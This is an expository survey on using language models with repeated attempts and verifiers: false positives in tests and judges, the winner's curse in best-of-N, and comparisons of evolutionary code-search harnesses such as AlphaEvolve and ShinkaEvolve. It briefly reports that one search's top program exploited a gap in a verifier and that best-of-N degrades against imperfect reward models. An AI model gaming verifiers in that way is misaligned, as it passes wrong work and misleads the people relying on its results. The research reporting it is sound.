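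Iyengar reanalysed the data and found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass the tests. The share of wrong programs that passed, f, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's errors are subtler. Weak models' accepted programs are still wrong more often, because these models write so many more wrong programs. For example, if the share of correct programs, p, is 0.1 and f is 1.5%, an accepted program is right 88% of the time, compared with 97% if p is 0.9 and f is 31%.

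This also means that a verifier's false positive rate may change when a developer switches to a better model. Adjusting the pass mark helps for verifiers that give a score. Iyengar looked at 19 reward models (models trained to score answers). With a fixed pass mark, 16 of them accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. Setting a separate pass mark for the stronger and weaker models, so that 90% of each one's right answers passed, reduced that number to 9.

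HumanEval is a hard test for the idea that search can replace skill, because a strong model gets most of the tasks right at the first attempt. On a benchmark where the strong model succeeds only 30% of the time, a weaker model can overtake it with enough attempts if more than 30% of the weaker model's accepted answers are right. The quality of the tests also affects the gap between weak and strong models. Stroebl and colleagues analysed 150 tasks and found a larger gap on the 70 where fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

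Still, their result casts some doubt on comparisons that use the same tests to pick and grade the answer. When DeepSeek's five attempts beat Sonnet's one at fixing reported bugs, any wrong fix that passed the tests counted as a success. Five attempts give more chances of producing such a fix than one, so the comparison probably favors DeepSeek somewhat.

### When another attempt does more harm than good

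A wrong answer can be worse than no answer, for example if a faulty program goes into use. Stroebl and colleagues gave a system one point for submitting a correct program, subtracted a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and gave zero if nothing passed. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts.

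Programs that pass the tests on later attempts are less likely to be correct, because easy problems drop out early. In a mathematical model with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Llama solves easy tasks with probability 0.87 and hard ones with probability 0.13, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. A program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails the tests, the task is probably hard, and a program that passes on the second attempt is right only 58% of the time. This falls to 42% for a program that first passes on the third attempt.

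Another attempt is worthwhile only if the odds that an accepted answer is right exceed the ratio of the harm from a wrong answer to the benefit of a right one. If the harm and benefit are equal, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after one, and if the harm is ten times the benefit, it should not try at all. The best limit varies considerably between models. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs rose more slowly with further attempts, so more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm.

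The same pattern appears in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts recheck solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions when the model had needed two attempts to get one accepted, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that rechecked solutions in the same way found far fewer errors. When the model had needed five to eight attempts, one rejected 24% of the solutions and the other 13%.

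### The gap between finding and selecting

Many tasks have no tests or proof checker, so the system must choose an answer in some other way. Brown and colleagues tried three methods on their MATH attempts: taking the most common final answer, taking the answer a reward model scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by those scores. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

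Voting stops helping because, as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. A right answer that appears in 20% of attempts wins if the wrong answers are scattered, but one that appears in 40% loses if a single wrong answer appears in 45%. More attempts only make these outcomes more certain. Voting can make a model more reliable on problems where its usual answer is right, but it can't pick out a right answer that the model rarely gives.

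Some of the gap on MATH may be lucky guesses that no verifier should accept. Better verifiers can close much of the rest. Iyengar applied Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers, to between 4 and 64 attempts by a larger Llama model. It picked a right answer on 86% to 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. On GPQA's science questions, it did so only about 43% of the time, less often than a language model judge did with a single call.

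The gap also appears in recent work on questions about videos. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage on one benchmark from 78.8% to 82.5%, but raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 58.9% to 59.0%. On another benchmark, one of the verifiers was more accurate when it answered the questions itself than when it chose among the candidates, so the search used extra computation and made the result worse.

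### What different verifiers miss

A verifier can also reject correct answers. If it accepts only half of them, the effect is the same as halving p. The system needs about twice as many attempts when successes are rare, and a larger share of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. The table lists typical errors of both kinds.

| Verifier | Wrong answers it may accept | Right answers it may reject |
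|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Programs that fail on untested inputs | Programs whose valid output the tests did not anticipate |
| Numerical checks | Formulas that match to many digits but are not exact | Solutions in a form the checking program can't handle |
| Model judges | Plausible errors, including ones the proposer shares | Valid arguments with unfamiliar conventions |
| Majority votes | The model's most common error | Right answers that the model rarely gives |
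| Human referees | Errors that the referees overlook | Sound work that they misunderstand |
| Proof checkers | Proofs of a statement that differs from the intended question | Sound arguments that the model can't write formally |

Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results when run repeatedly on the same repair. Some of these tests occasionally rejected the benchmark's own solution. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests, often because the tests accepted only one output when several were valid.

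Stroebl and colleagues regard false negatives as less serious than false positives, because a system can keep trying until a right answer passes. But retrying does not help if the verifier can't recognize a correct solution at all. Two problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems came close to this. One asked for a surface with many singularities, and the other for an algorithm to decide whether a knot has unknotting number 1, meaning that a single crossing change can undo it. Epoch AI checks each solution with a program written for that problem. In June 2026 it changed the wording of the surface problem because the verifier could not yet handle one method of solving it. In July it removed both problems because their verifiers were not reliable enough at detecting correct solutions, which also made a model's failure on them weak evidence about its skill.

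Epoch AI also guards against false positives by adding a solution to its main results chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it, according to *About FrontierMath* (2026). Benchmarks with known answers contain errors too. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists corrections to 123 problems in the first three tiers and 12 in the fourth.

Asking several models to judge an answer helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they tend to make the same errors. In Iyengar's data on MATH-500, a single judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. If eight such judges erred independently, at least six of them would accept a wrong answer about 14% of the time, but at least six accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from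 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, where the judges shared fewer errors, the nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, describes similar problems in practice. The model that checked the proofs raised false objections, some of them about differences in convention, and a proof could still be wrong when the model found no error. A flawed lemma that both models accepted would have passed, as would a simulation that confirmed a claim only for the one random seed it used.

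Requiring more agreement before accepting an answer lowers the false positive rate but leaves more questions unanswered. *VERDICT* (2026) used four programs to read chemical structures from images in documents. A single program was right 64% of the time. When at least two had to agree, the system answered for 82% of images and was right on 89% of those. When three had to agree, it answered for 52% and was right on 98.5% of those. A system with only one attempt per problem may do better without a filter. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar found that filtering an agent's single repair through a model judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct repairs and the agent had no second repair to submit.

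Human referees can judge work that no program can check, but they are too slow and expensive for a large search. First Proof, for example, tests AI systems on mathematicians' unpublished results. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a round of First Proof in which thirty experts reviewed just 39 submissions. The judgements were partly subjective, and someone has to repeat the work for every new system.

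Proof checkers come closest to a false positive rate of zero, so they allow the largest searches. Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark consists of Lean versions of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its checker compares the theorem in each submission with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies each logical step. The result still depends on the kernel, the comparison program and the isolated environment they run in.

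The result depends even more on whether the formal statement matches the question. Erdős problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. A proof-search agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading is still open. Both proofs were valid, but which one answers Erdős's question depends on how "density" is interpreted. To reduce the risk of a mismatch, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 statements from a public library, and Bloom reviewed the other 18, which a program had translated into Lean.

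A strict checker also rejects sound mathematics. A model may find a correct argument but run out of budget before writing it in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks standard results the argument uses. Formal benchmarks can therefore substantially underestimate a model's mathematical ability.

### Choosing by a noisy score

When a verifier gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the attempt with the best score usually owes part of it to luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Suppose a system writes 100 versions of a program and times each one once. The true running times have a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds and the timing errors have a standard deviation of 4, so the measured times have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If both are normally distributed, the fastest measured time is on average 2.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 milliseconds, below the mean. Real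 differences account for 9/25 of the variance in measured times, so the winner is really about 4.5 milliseconds faster than average, and timing error accounts for the other 8.

With 400 timings in total, measuring each version more accurately helps more here than writing more versions. Writing 400 versions and timing each once raises the real gain to 5.3 milliseconds. Timing each of the original 100 versions four times halves the error and raises the gain to 6.3 milliseconds.

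Timing the winner again gives an unbiased estimate of its speed. Settings chosen on test data, including agent designs, likewise need to be measured again on new data. *VERDICT* picked its voting rules on the same images it used to measure them, and notes that the measured accuracy is therefore too high. For the stricter rule, the statistically guaranteed accuracy was 94.0% rather than 98.5%.

More attempts always help a little in the timing example, but they can do harm when the highest scores belong to bad answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but gets the top score. Best-of-N will pick such an answer about 1% of the time with 10 attempts, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. This can happen even if the model doesn't look for flaws in the verifier, though search can also exploit them systematically.

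*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N can, under strict conditions, work as well as any method if N is well chosen, but that it gets worse beyond a certain N. In the paper's experiments on GSM8K with an imperfect reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, even though the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising.

They also proved a limit that applies to every method of selection. In the worst case, the result falls short of a better model's by at least

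¼ · √(C · ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on typical answers, and C measures how much more often the better model gives its answers than the original model does. If the better model is simply the original one with its wrong answers removed, C is 1/p. To keep the loss the same on a problem ten times as hard, the squared error must then be ten times smaller, which agrees with the formula for accepted answers.

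Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion by measuring how often people or a strong model would prefer the chosen answer to a typical one. On this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal under mild conditions, though too large an N still does harm. Both papers propose methods that prevent this harm by penalizing answers the original model is unlikely to give. This is sensible in ordinary conversation, where a strange answer with a very high score is probably an error. On a hard problem, however, the penalty also falls on right answers, because the model rarely gives them.

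Iyengar's analysis shows that the best score is a good guide only if a large enough share of the highest-scoring answers is right. On SWE-Bench Verified, choosing the repair with the highest score beat every fixed pass mark when there were two or more attempts. On GPQA, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score did worse than using one judge. A developer can tell which case applies by checking a small sample of answers by hand before running a large search.

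## What happens when the search method changes and the model stays the same

Even with a perfect verifier, the designer of a harness has to decide how to use the attempts. The harness can request a thousand independent programs, or it can show the model its best programs so far and ask for improvements. Several research groups have compared such methods while keeping the model, verifier and budget fixed. Most of their experiments are on evolutionary code search, in which a model rewrites earlier programs and the harness chooses which ones to develop further.

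### One round, step by step

A common test problem is circle packing, which means fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The model writes a program that outputs two coordinates and a radius for each circle, 78 numbers in total. The verifier checks that none of the 325 pairs of circles overlap and that every circle lies inside the square, then adds up the radii.

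An easy solution is a five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1, plus a small circle in a gap between four of them. The small circle can have a radius of at most 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041, so the score is 2.541. The best known packings score about 2.636, so the differences between search methods fall within a range of less than 0.1.

Suppose the archive contains the grid program and a few variants. The harness first chooses a parent program to improve. If it always chose the best one, it could get stuck, because a well-tuned grid may score higher than a new layout with more potential. Most harnesses therefore choose at random but favour high scores. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system that usually picks each program with a probability proportional to one divided by its rank. With four programs, this rule picks the best 48% of the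 time and the worst 12%.

The harness then builds a prompt from the task, the parent program and usually a few other programs as examples. The model returns either a whole new program or a replacement for part of the parent. For example, it may replace the fixed grid with a call to a standard numerical optimizer, which shifts the circles until the radii stop growing. Each time this candidate program runs, it does its own search without a language model.

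Next, the harness runs the new program under a time limit and scores the output. In CodeEvolve, a program that crashes scores zero, and its error message can go into later prompts. Each program that runs goes into the archive with its score, and the next round begins. Some systems also train the model during the search, but in the experiments below the model stays the same.

Harnesses differ mainly in how they choose parents and keep the archive varied. With *island populations*, several archives develop independently and occasionally exchange their best programs. *MAP-Elites* sorts programs into cells by features such as length or running time and keeps only the best program in each cell. *Tree search* treats each program as a branching point and picks the next parent by weighing how well its descendants have scored against how rarely the search has tried it.

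Most rounds of search do not contribute to the best program found. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four harnesses on 16 tasks. On the mathematical tasks, the median chain from the starting program to the best one was only six steps long. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run. The models most often adjusted numerical settings, but edits that changed the algorithm's structure, made it more efficient or added an external library were more likely to raise the score.

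### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

This kind of search became widely known through FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of grid points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, with three possible values for each coordinate, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

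The model wrote only a small part of each program, the function that assigns each point a priority. The researchers supplied the rest, a fixed skeleton that adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. Each prompt showed two earlier versions of the function, with the better one second, and ended with the header of a third for the model to complete. The harness kept several separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours it cleared the worse half of the islands and restarted each one with a top program from a surviving island.

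The results took on the order of a million attempts. Even so, only four of 140 runs found the 512-point set, and at that rate 24 runs give an even chance of finding it. The discovery therefore depended on repeating whole runs as well as on the evolution within each run.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that can rewrite entire codebases. It uses a fast Gemini model to generate many ideas and a stronger one to generate better ideas. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for this setting, which dated from 1969. AlphaEvolve developed the search procedure behind that result over 15 successive changes to the code, so feedback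 probably contributed a good deal.

### Simple methods at the same price

A discovery made with a complicated harness does not show that the complications were necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared three search methods on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's list, using Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem for each method. One of the methods was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve that uses islands, an archive and selection by score. The simplest method requested independent programs with the same prompt and kept the best.

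The other alternative was a simple sequential method. The model writes a batch of 20 programs, and each prompt for the next batch includes three of them, along with their scores. The method picks these three at random from the programs that ran successfully, without favouring high scores. After ten batches it starts over.

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. The sequential method won on four, tied on two and lost on three. Gideoni and colleagues could run ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a difference of one or two problems means little. The results suggest that ShinkaEvolve's extra components gave no large advantage. It also took about ten hours per problem, compared with one to three for the simple methods.

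All three methods did badly on one problem, finding the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, but ShinkaEvolve reached only 402 and the simple methods 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, and we can't tell from this comparison which of them led to its better result.

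Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. Both of the simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization tasks from ALE-Bench, a programming benchmark, with each method writing 50 programs per task.

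When scores are noisy, a better search method may not help. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS and independent sampling to design small agents. Each agent was a program that could call a weak model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times to answer questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition. A design's score came from answering 30 questions three times each. On the next year's questions, the winning designs' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, while the accuracy of a plain majority vote fell by about five. The majority vote also did better than all the winning designs.

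The new questions may have been harder, but much of the extra drop was probably due to the winner's curse. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the designs ten times per question, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's design and the one from independent sampling. Retesting the top fifth of the designs before choosing one helped more than using a better search method. With retesting, independent sampling produced a design about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

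### Thirty harnesses compared

A few runs are rarely enough to tell a better harness from a lucky one. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) made more than 3.1 million attempts with 30 harnesses. They ran each harness five times on each of the 12 combinations of four models and three problems. The problems were circle packing, an inequality from analysis, and the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

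Gupta and colleagues used as their baseline a greedy search that always prompts the model to improve the best program so far. Unlike independent sampling, this baseline already used feedback. They then added one feature at a time until they had rebuilt two existing systems, OpenEvolve (an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve) and the tree search from TTT-Discover.

The harness that did best overall was almost as simple as the baseline. It develops the best program four times out of five and otherwise picks one at random from all earlier programs. Its advantage across the 12 combinations was not significant after a standard correction for the number of harnesses (p = 0.678). The uncorrected p-value was 0.023, which would be significant if the study had tested only this harness. But if 30 harnesses are no better than the baseline and the tests are independent, there is about an even chance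 that at least one will look this good by luck. No other harness was significantly better than the baseline either, and the complete versions of OpenEvolve ranked last.

Five runs can easily miss a moderate improvement, so this does not show that all harnesses are equally good. Some features seemed to help in particular cases, such as tree search on the Heilbronn problem, but lowered scores elsewhere. The models were also fairly small, with 3 to 120 billion parameters. A stronger model might make better use of a varied archive or a long prompt, or it might need the harness even less.

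Since no harness was best in every case, Gupta and colleagues tried choosing one during the search. Their adaptive method starts 12 harnesses and keeps the five with the best scores after a quarter of a run, two after half and one after three quarters. This uses as many attempts as five full runs. The table compares it with other ways of using that many attempts.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
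| One randomly chosen harness, run five times | 82.49% |
| Greedy baseline, run five times | 84.35% |
| Five randomly chosen harnesses, run once each | 84.54% |
| Twelve harnesses, cut to five, two and one | 85.75% |

The gain over the baseline is modest, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from one problem, Heilbronn. Over 60% of the gain comes from the smallest model's Heilbronn score, which rose from 24.5% to 35.1%. Another small model did worse on Heilbronn with the adaptive method than with the baseline. Changing the model made a much larger difference than changing the harness. The greedy baseline scored 91.3% on Heilbronn with a 20-billion-parameter model, using a fifth as many attempts as the smallest model.

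### One run or forty

The best search method can also depend on the number of runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three harnesses with the same model, GPT-5-mini, on five tasks. They ran each harness 40 times on each task, with 200 rounds per run. From the recorded scores, they could calculate the expected result of any smaller budget, such as 20 runs of ten rounds.

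One task, Cloudcast, is to plan cheap data transfers between cloud data centres. The table gives the expected best score, in thousandths, from one full run and from 40 runs.

| Harness | One run | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX ranks last with one run but first with 40. This can happen because the best of many runs depends on how much the scores vary as well as on their average, so a harness that often fails but occasionally does very well can be a good choice for 40 runs even if it is a poor choice for one. Suppose one harness averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 9 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected best of 40 runs is 12.2 for the first and 13.3 for the second.

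The leader also changed on the Heilbronn problem, from AdaEvolve with one run to EvoX with 40. On a third task, transaction scheduling, the top program exploited a gap in the verifier, so the ranking there is a poor measure of search quality. Oved and colleagues note that papers usually report a single run, sometimes up to three. The $20 comparison with ShinkaEvolve has this weakness too.

There was no general rule for dividing a budget between more runs and longer ones. On PRISM, a task about placing models on shared graphics processors, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds when given a tenth of the full budget, or 800 attempts. With the same budget, OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds. The scores on this task were very close, so the exact numbers may not mean much. But the best division also varied on the other tasks, and Oved and colleagues know of no way to predict it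 without trying the alternatives.

### When feedback helps

Feedback helps on some tasks. Gideoni and colleagues also tested their two simple methods on ten past machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each. The sequential method matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six of the ten, but independent sampling did so on only two. Even the independent programs needed some feedback, because they almost never ran at first. The datasets had quirks that the task descriptions left out, so the model had to read the error messages and fix the programs.

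*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compared 12 sequential harnesses with independent attempts on five tasks, giving each method the same token budget. The sequential harnesses generally did better at finding a short route through 100 cities, while independent attempts generally did better at circle packing. This may be because a route can improve through many small changes, whereas a packing program gets most of its score from one good idea, such as calling a numerical optimizer.

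On every task, several sequential harnesses beat independent attempts, but which ones varied from task to task. Someone facing a new task would not know which to choose, so judging sequential search by the best of the 12 overstates how well it works. Successive programs often became more and more alike, so if the first few were poor, the search could settle on variations of a poor idea.

Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, spending part of the tokens on independent attempts and then starting the sequential search from the best one. With the same total budget, this raised the scores of three established harnesses, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, by 2% to 21%. The gains appeared on all five tasks, so a good starting point seems to be one of the few improvements in this research that carry over from task to task.

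### Can a better harness replace a larger model?

Tanveer (2026) argues in *LEVI* that a better search method can make up for a weaker model. The LEVI harness starts with a set of deliberately different programs and uses a MAP-Elites archive to keep the search varied. It sends about nine in ten requests to cheaper models and reserves a stronger one for proposing new kinds of solution. LEVI beat the best published score on six of seven tasks from computer systems research. It spent $4.50 on most tasks, compared with $15 to $30 for the published runs, which used GPT-5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro.

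That comparison changes both the model and the harness. In a second experiment, Tanveer gave LEVI and three other harnesses the same small model, Qwen3-30B, and 750 evaluations each. One task was to schedule jobs on cheap cloud computers that the provider can withdraw at any time. LEVI came close to its final score after about 50 evaluations, while OpenEvolve needed more than 600 to approach the same level. Without the varied starting programs, LEVI's score fell from 50.2 to 42.3, hardly better than the program it was supposed to improve. This fits Sakarvadia and colleagues' finding that a good start matters.

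Tanveer also tried removing the stronger model on three tasks, with a budget of $0.50 for each. On two, the final scores were similar or slightly better without it. On the third, spreading work evenly across processors, the small model alone stopped at 57.2 in every run, while the mixture of models averaged 63.9. The small model could refine the kinds of solution it had but never found the better kind. A good harness can therefore replace a larger model only where the small model has some chance of producing the necessary idea. LEVI also needs more evaluations than other systems in some cases, so it may save nothing when each evaluation takes hours.

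Assumpção and colleagues also found that their harness mattered. Using the small model Qwen3-Coder-30B, they compared the full CodeEvolve system with a version that repeatedly asked the model to improve the starting program without showing it any other attempts. On a packing problem with 32 circles, the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published score, but the reduced version and a simpler form of evolution did not.

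These results are hard to fully reconcile with those of Gideoni and colleagues. Part of the explanation may be that researchers know best how to set up their own methods. Gideoni and colleagues had to adjust ShinkaEvolve's settings before it could compete with their simple methods, and another team might have adjusted them differently.

### The human choice of what to search

People choose the form of the candidates, and this choice can matter more than the search method. The uncertainty inequality, one of the nine problems Gideoni and colleagues studied, limits how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values. In AlphaEvolve's version, each candidate function is a sum of four terms. AlphaEvolve's search improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better), and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods also reached 0.3521.

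Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow eight terms and rescaled the terms to keep the calculation accurate. With this version, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The reformulation improved the bound more than ten times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had. When they instead restricted the circle-packing problem by limiting the radius of the circles to 0.1, all three methods stopped at the same lower score.

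A smaller search space can be better, though, if it leaves out mostly bad candidates. FunSearch first raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the winning program, they noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then searched only among symmetric solutions, which made higher dimensions feasible, and raised the bound to 2.2202. The second gain was more than four times as large as the first, and it depended on people recognizing the pattern in the program.

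Prompts can also contain expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing suggests circles of different sizes, with larger ones near the centre, and names a suitable optimization package. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published score in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that described only the task. This is weak evidence, because a split at least this favourable to the hints would occur one time in five if the prompts were equally good. The same hints lowered the scores of both simple methods, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct that system's particular mistakes.

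Choosing a good search space can take far longer than the search itself, and a budget in dollars or tokens leaves out this work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules led it to valid solutions. Gideoni and colleagues point to similar experience in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), in which Tao and three co-authors applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. A better formulation or the mention of a useful theorem could decide whether the search made progress or got stuck.

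### What each part added in circle packing

The $20 circle-packing tests all used the same family of models, so we can roughly separate the effects of attempts, feedback and harness design. The simple grid scores 2.541, and independent attempts reached 2.632. The sequential method, which adds feedback, reached 2.63590, and ShinkaEvolve, which adds islands, an archive and selection by score, reached 2.63598. Most of the improvement over the grid (0.091 of 0.095) therefore came from the model's skill and repeated attempts. Feedback added about 0.004, and the more elaborate harness added less than 0.0001.

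But the small gains at the end matter most for a discovery. Independent attempts fell just short of 2.634, the best packing score known before AlphaEvolve, and the sequential method passed it. Human knowledge could also substitute for feedback. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers gave the model a function that calculates the largest possible radii for any set of centres, and independent sampling then matched ShinkaEvolve's best score in 1,000 attempts.

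With a weaker model, the choice of harness made a much larger difference. Assumpção and colleagues ran three harnesses on the same problem with Qwen3-Coder-30B and equal budgets. Over three runs each, CodeEvolve averaged 2.636, OpenEvolve 2.550 and ShinkaEvolve 2.476, which is worse than the simple grid. A strong model can probably write a nearly optimal packing program in one of its independent attempts, so the harness adds little. A weaker model that can reach such a program only through a series of improvements depends much more on which programs the harness shows it.

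## What happens when the model is weakened, replaced or removed

Comparisons of harnesses keep the model fixed, so they can't show how much the model contributes. To measure that, researchers keep the verifier and the budget fixed, replace the model with something else, and see how much worse the results get.

### The substitution test

The replacement can be a weaker language model, a random generator or a *genetic algorithm*, which randomly changes its best candidates and combines parts of them. If random search does as well as the model, the model was only a source of candidates. If random search finds nothing, the model's proposals were essential, at least at that budget.

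The result depends on whether the budget is measured in verifier calls or in money. A random generator can produce a candidate almost instantly and for almost nothing, while a model may take a minute and cost several cents. Giving both the same number of verifier calls therefore favours the model, because it ignores the price of the proposals, while giving both the same amount of money allows random search far more attempts. The choice of unit matters less when each check is slow and expensive, because checking then accounts for most of the cost either way.

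The replacement also contains human knowledge. Random strings of characters almost never form a working program, so experimenters usually have the replacement build candidates from sensible parts. If it is a genetic algorithm, they also decide which changes it may make. The better these parts and changes are, the less the model can improve on the replacement.

The test also does not give separate percentages for search and model skill. Suppose a better model raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 1%, and a larger budget raises the number of attempts from 100 to 1,000. Together, they raise the chance of solving the problem from about 10% to almost 100%. Whichever change comes first adds 54 percentage points, and the other adds 37. The same better model therefore looks more valuable in a test with 100 attempts than in one with 1,000. Reporting how many attempts each proposer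 needs to reach the same success rate is more informative. In this example, the weaker model always needs about ten times as many.

### A score that favours the wrong proposer

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) searched for quantum error-correcting codes and found that the choice of score can even reverse the result. These codes protect the information in k logical qubits from errors by spreading it over n physical qubits. A code's distance, d, is the smallest number of physical qubits whose errors can change the stored information undetected. The team rated codes by kd²/n, which is 12 for a well-known code with n = 144, k = 12 and d = 12.

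The language models wrote Python programs that generate codes on grids of different shapes. Calculating k for a code is quick and exact, but calculating d can take about ten minutes. Cruz-Benito and colleagues therefore compared the proposers by k alone, adding up the highest k each one found on each of eight grids.

| Proposer | Evaluations | Sum of highest k |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written starting program | 21,962 | 276 |
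| Random search | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm that changes codes | 80,000 | 703 |
| Language model that changes programs | 213,216 | 704 |
| Genetic algorithm that changes programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |

By this measure, the genetic algorithm that changed programs easily beat the model, using a fifteenth of the evaluations. But its codes had a distance of at most 2, so they couldn't correct a single error. Codes like these can reach the highest possible k, n/2. Those maximums add up to 1,080 over the eight grids, so the algorithm's score was close to perfect.

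On the rating that includes distance, the model's best code reached 12.0, while neither genetic algorithm got above 4.0. This threefold gap is somewhat misleading, because the model's code was two separate copies of the well-known code. Excluding that code, the model's best rating was 8.0, twice the genetic algorithms' best. On two of the eight grids, the model's programs failed and the simpler genetic algorithm found codes with a distance of 4 to 6.

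Even the twofold gap may not be due to the model, because the test changed the feedback as well as the proposer. The model received distance estimates, though these were far too high for many codes, while the genetic algorithm that changed programs received none. The human-written starting program also contained the pattern that the model's best codes follow. The model's most striking idea was to use only one variable in each of the two polynomials that define a code. This raised its score by 40%, but every code of this kind in the study's catalogue has a distance of only 2 or 4.

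The comparison with random search is easier to interpret. The study calls it an equal-budget comparison, though the model had more than twice as many evaluations. Still, raising random search's budget tenfold, from 8,000 to 80,000 evaluations, increased the sum of k only from 172 to 299, barely above the starting program's sum. If each further tenfold increase gave the same 1.7-fold gain, random search would need nearly three million evaluations to match the model's sum of 704. This rough extrapolation suggests that the difference in budgets doesn't explain the gap.

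### How much the model needs feedback

A model's advantage may come from what it knows at the start or from what it learns during the search. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) tested both possibilities. Mimetic operators are formulas that approximate derivatives on a grid of points while exactly preserving properties such as conservation. The model chose only the structure of each formula, such as its intended accuracy and the number of points it uses near a boundary. A conventional solver calculated the coefficients, and a separate verifier tested the result.

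The study used 1,200 solver calls in total to compare seven ways of choosing the structure. The table shows the share of proposals the verifier accepted.

| Proposer | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Model with full test results of earlier designs | 55.0% |
| Model with an archive of varied designs | 53.3% |
| Rules based on expert knowledge | 50.0% |
| Model with only the structure of earlier designs | 26.7% |
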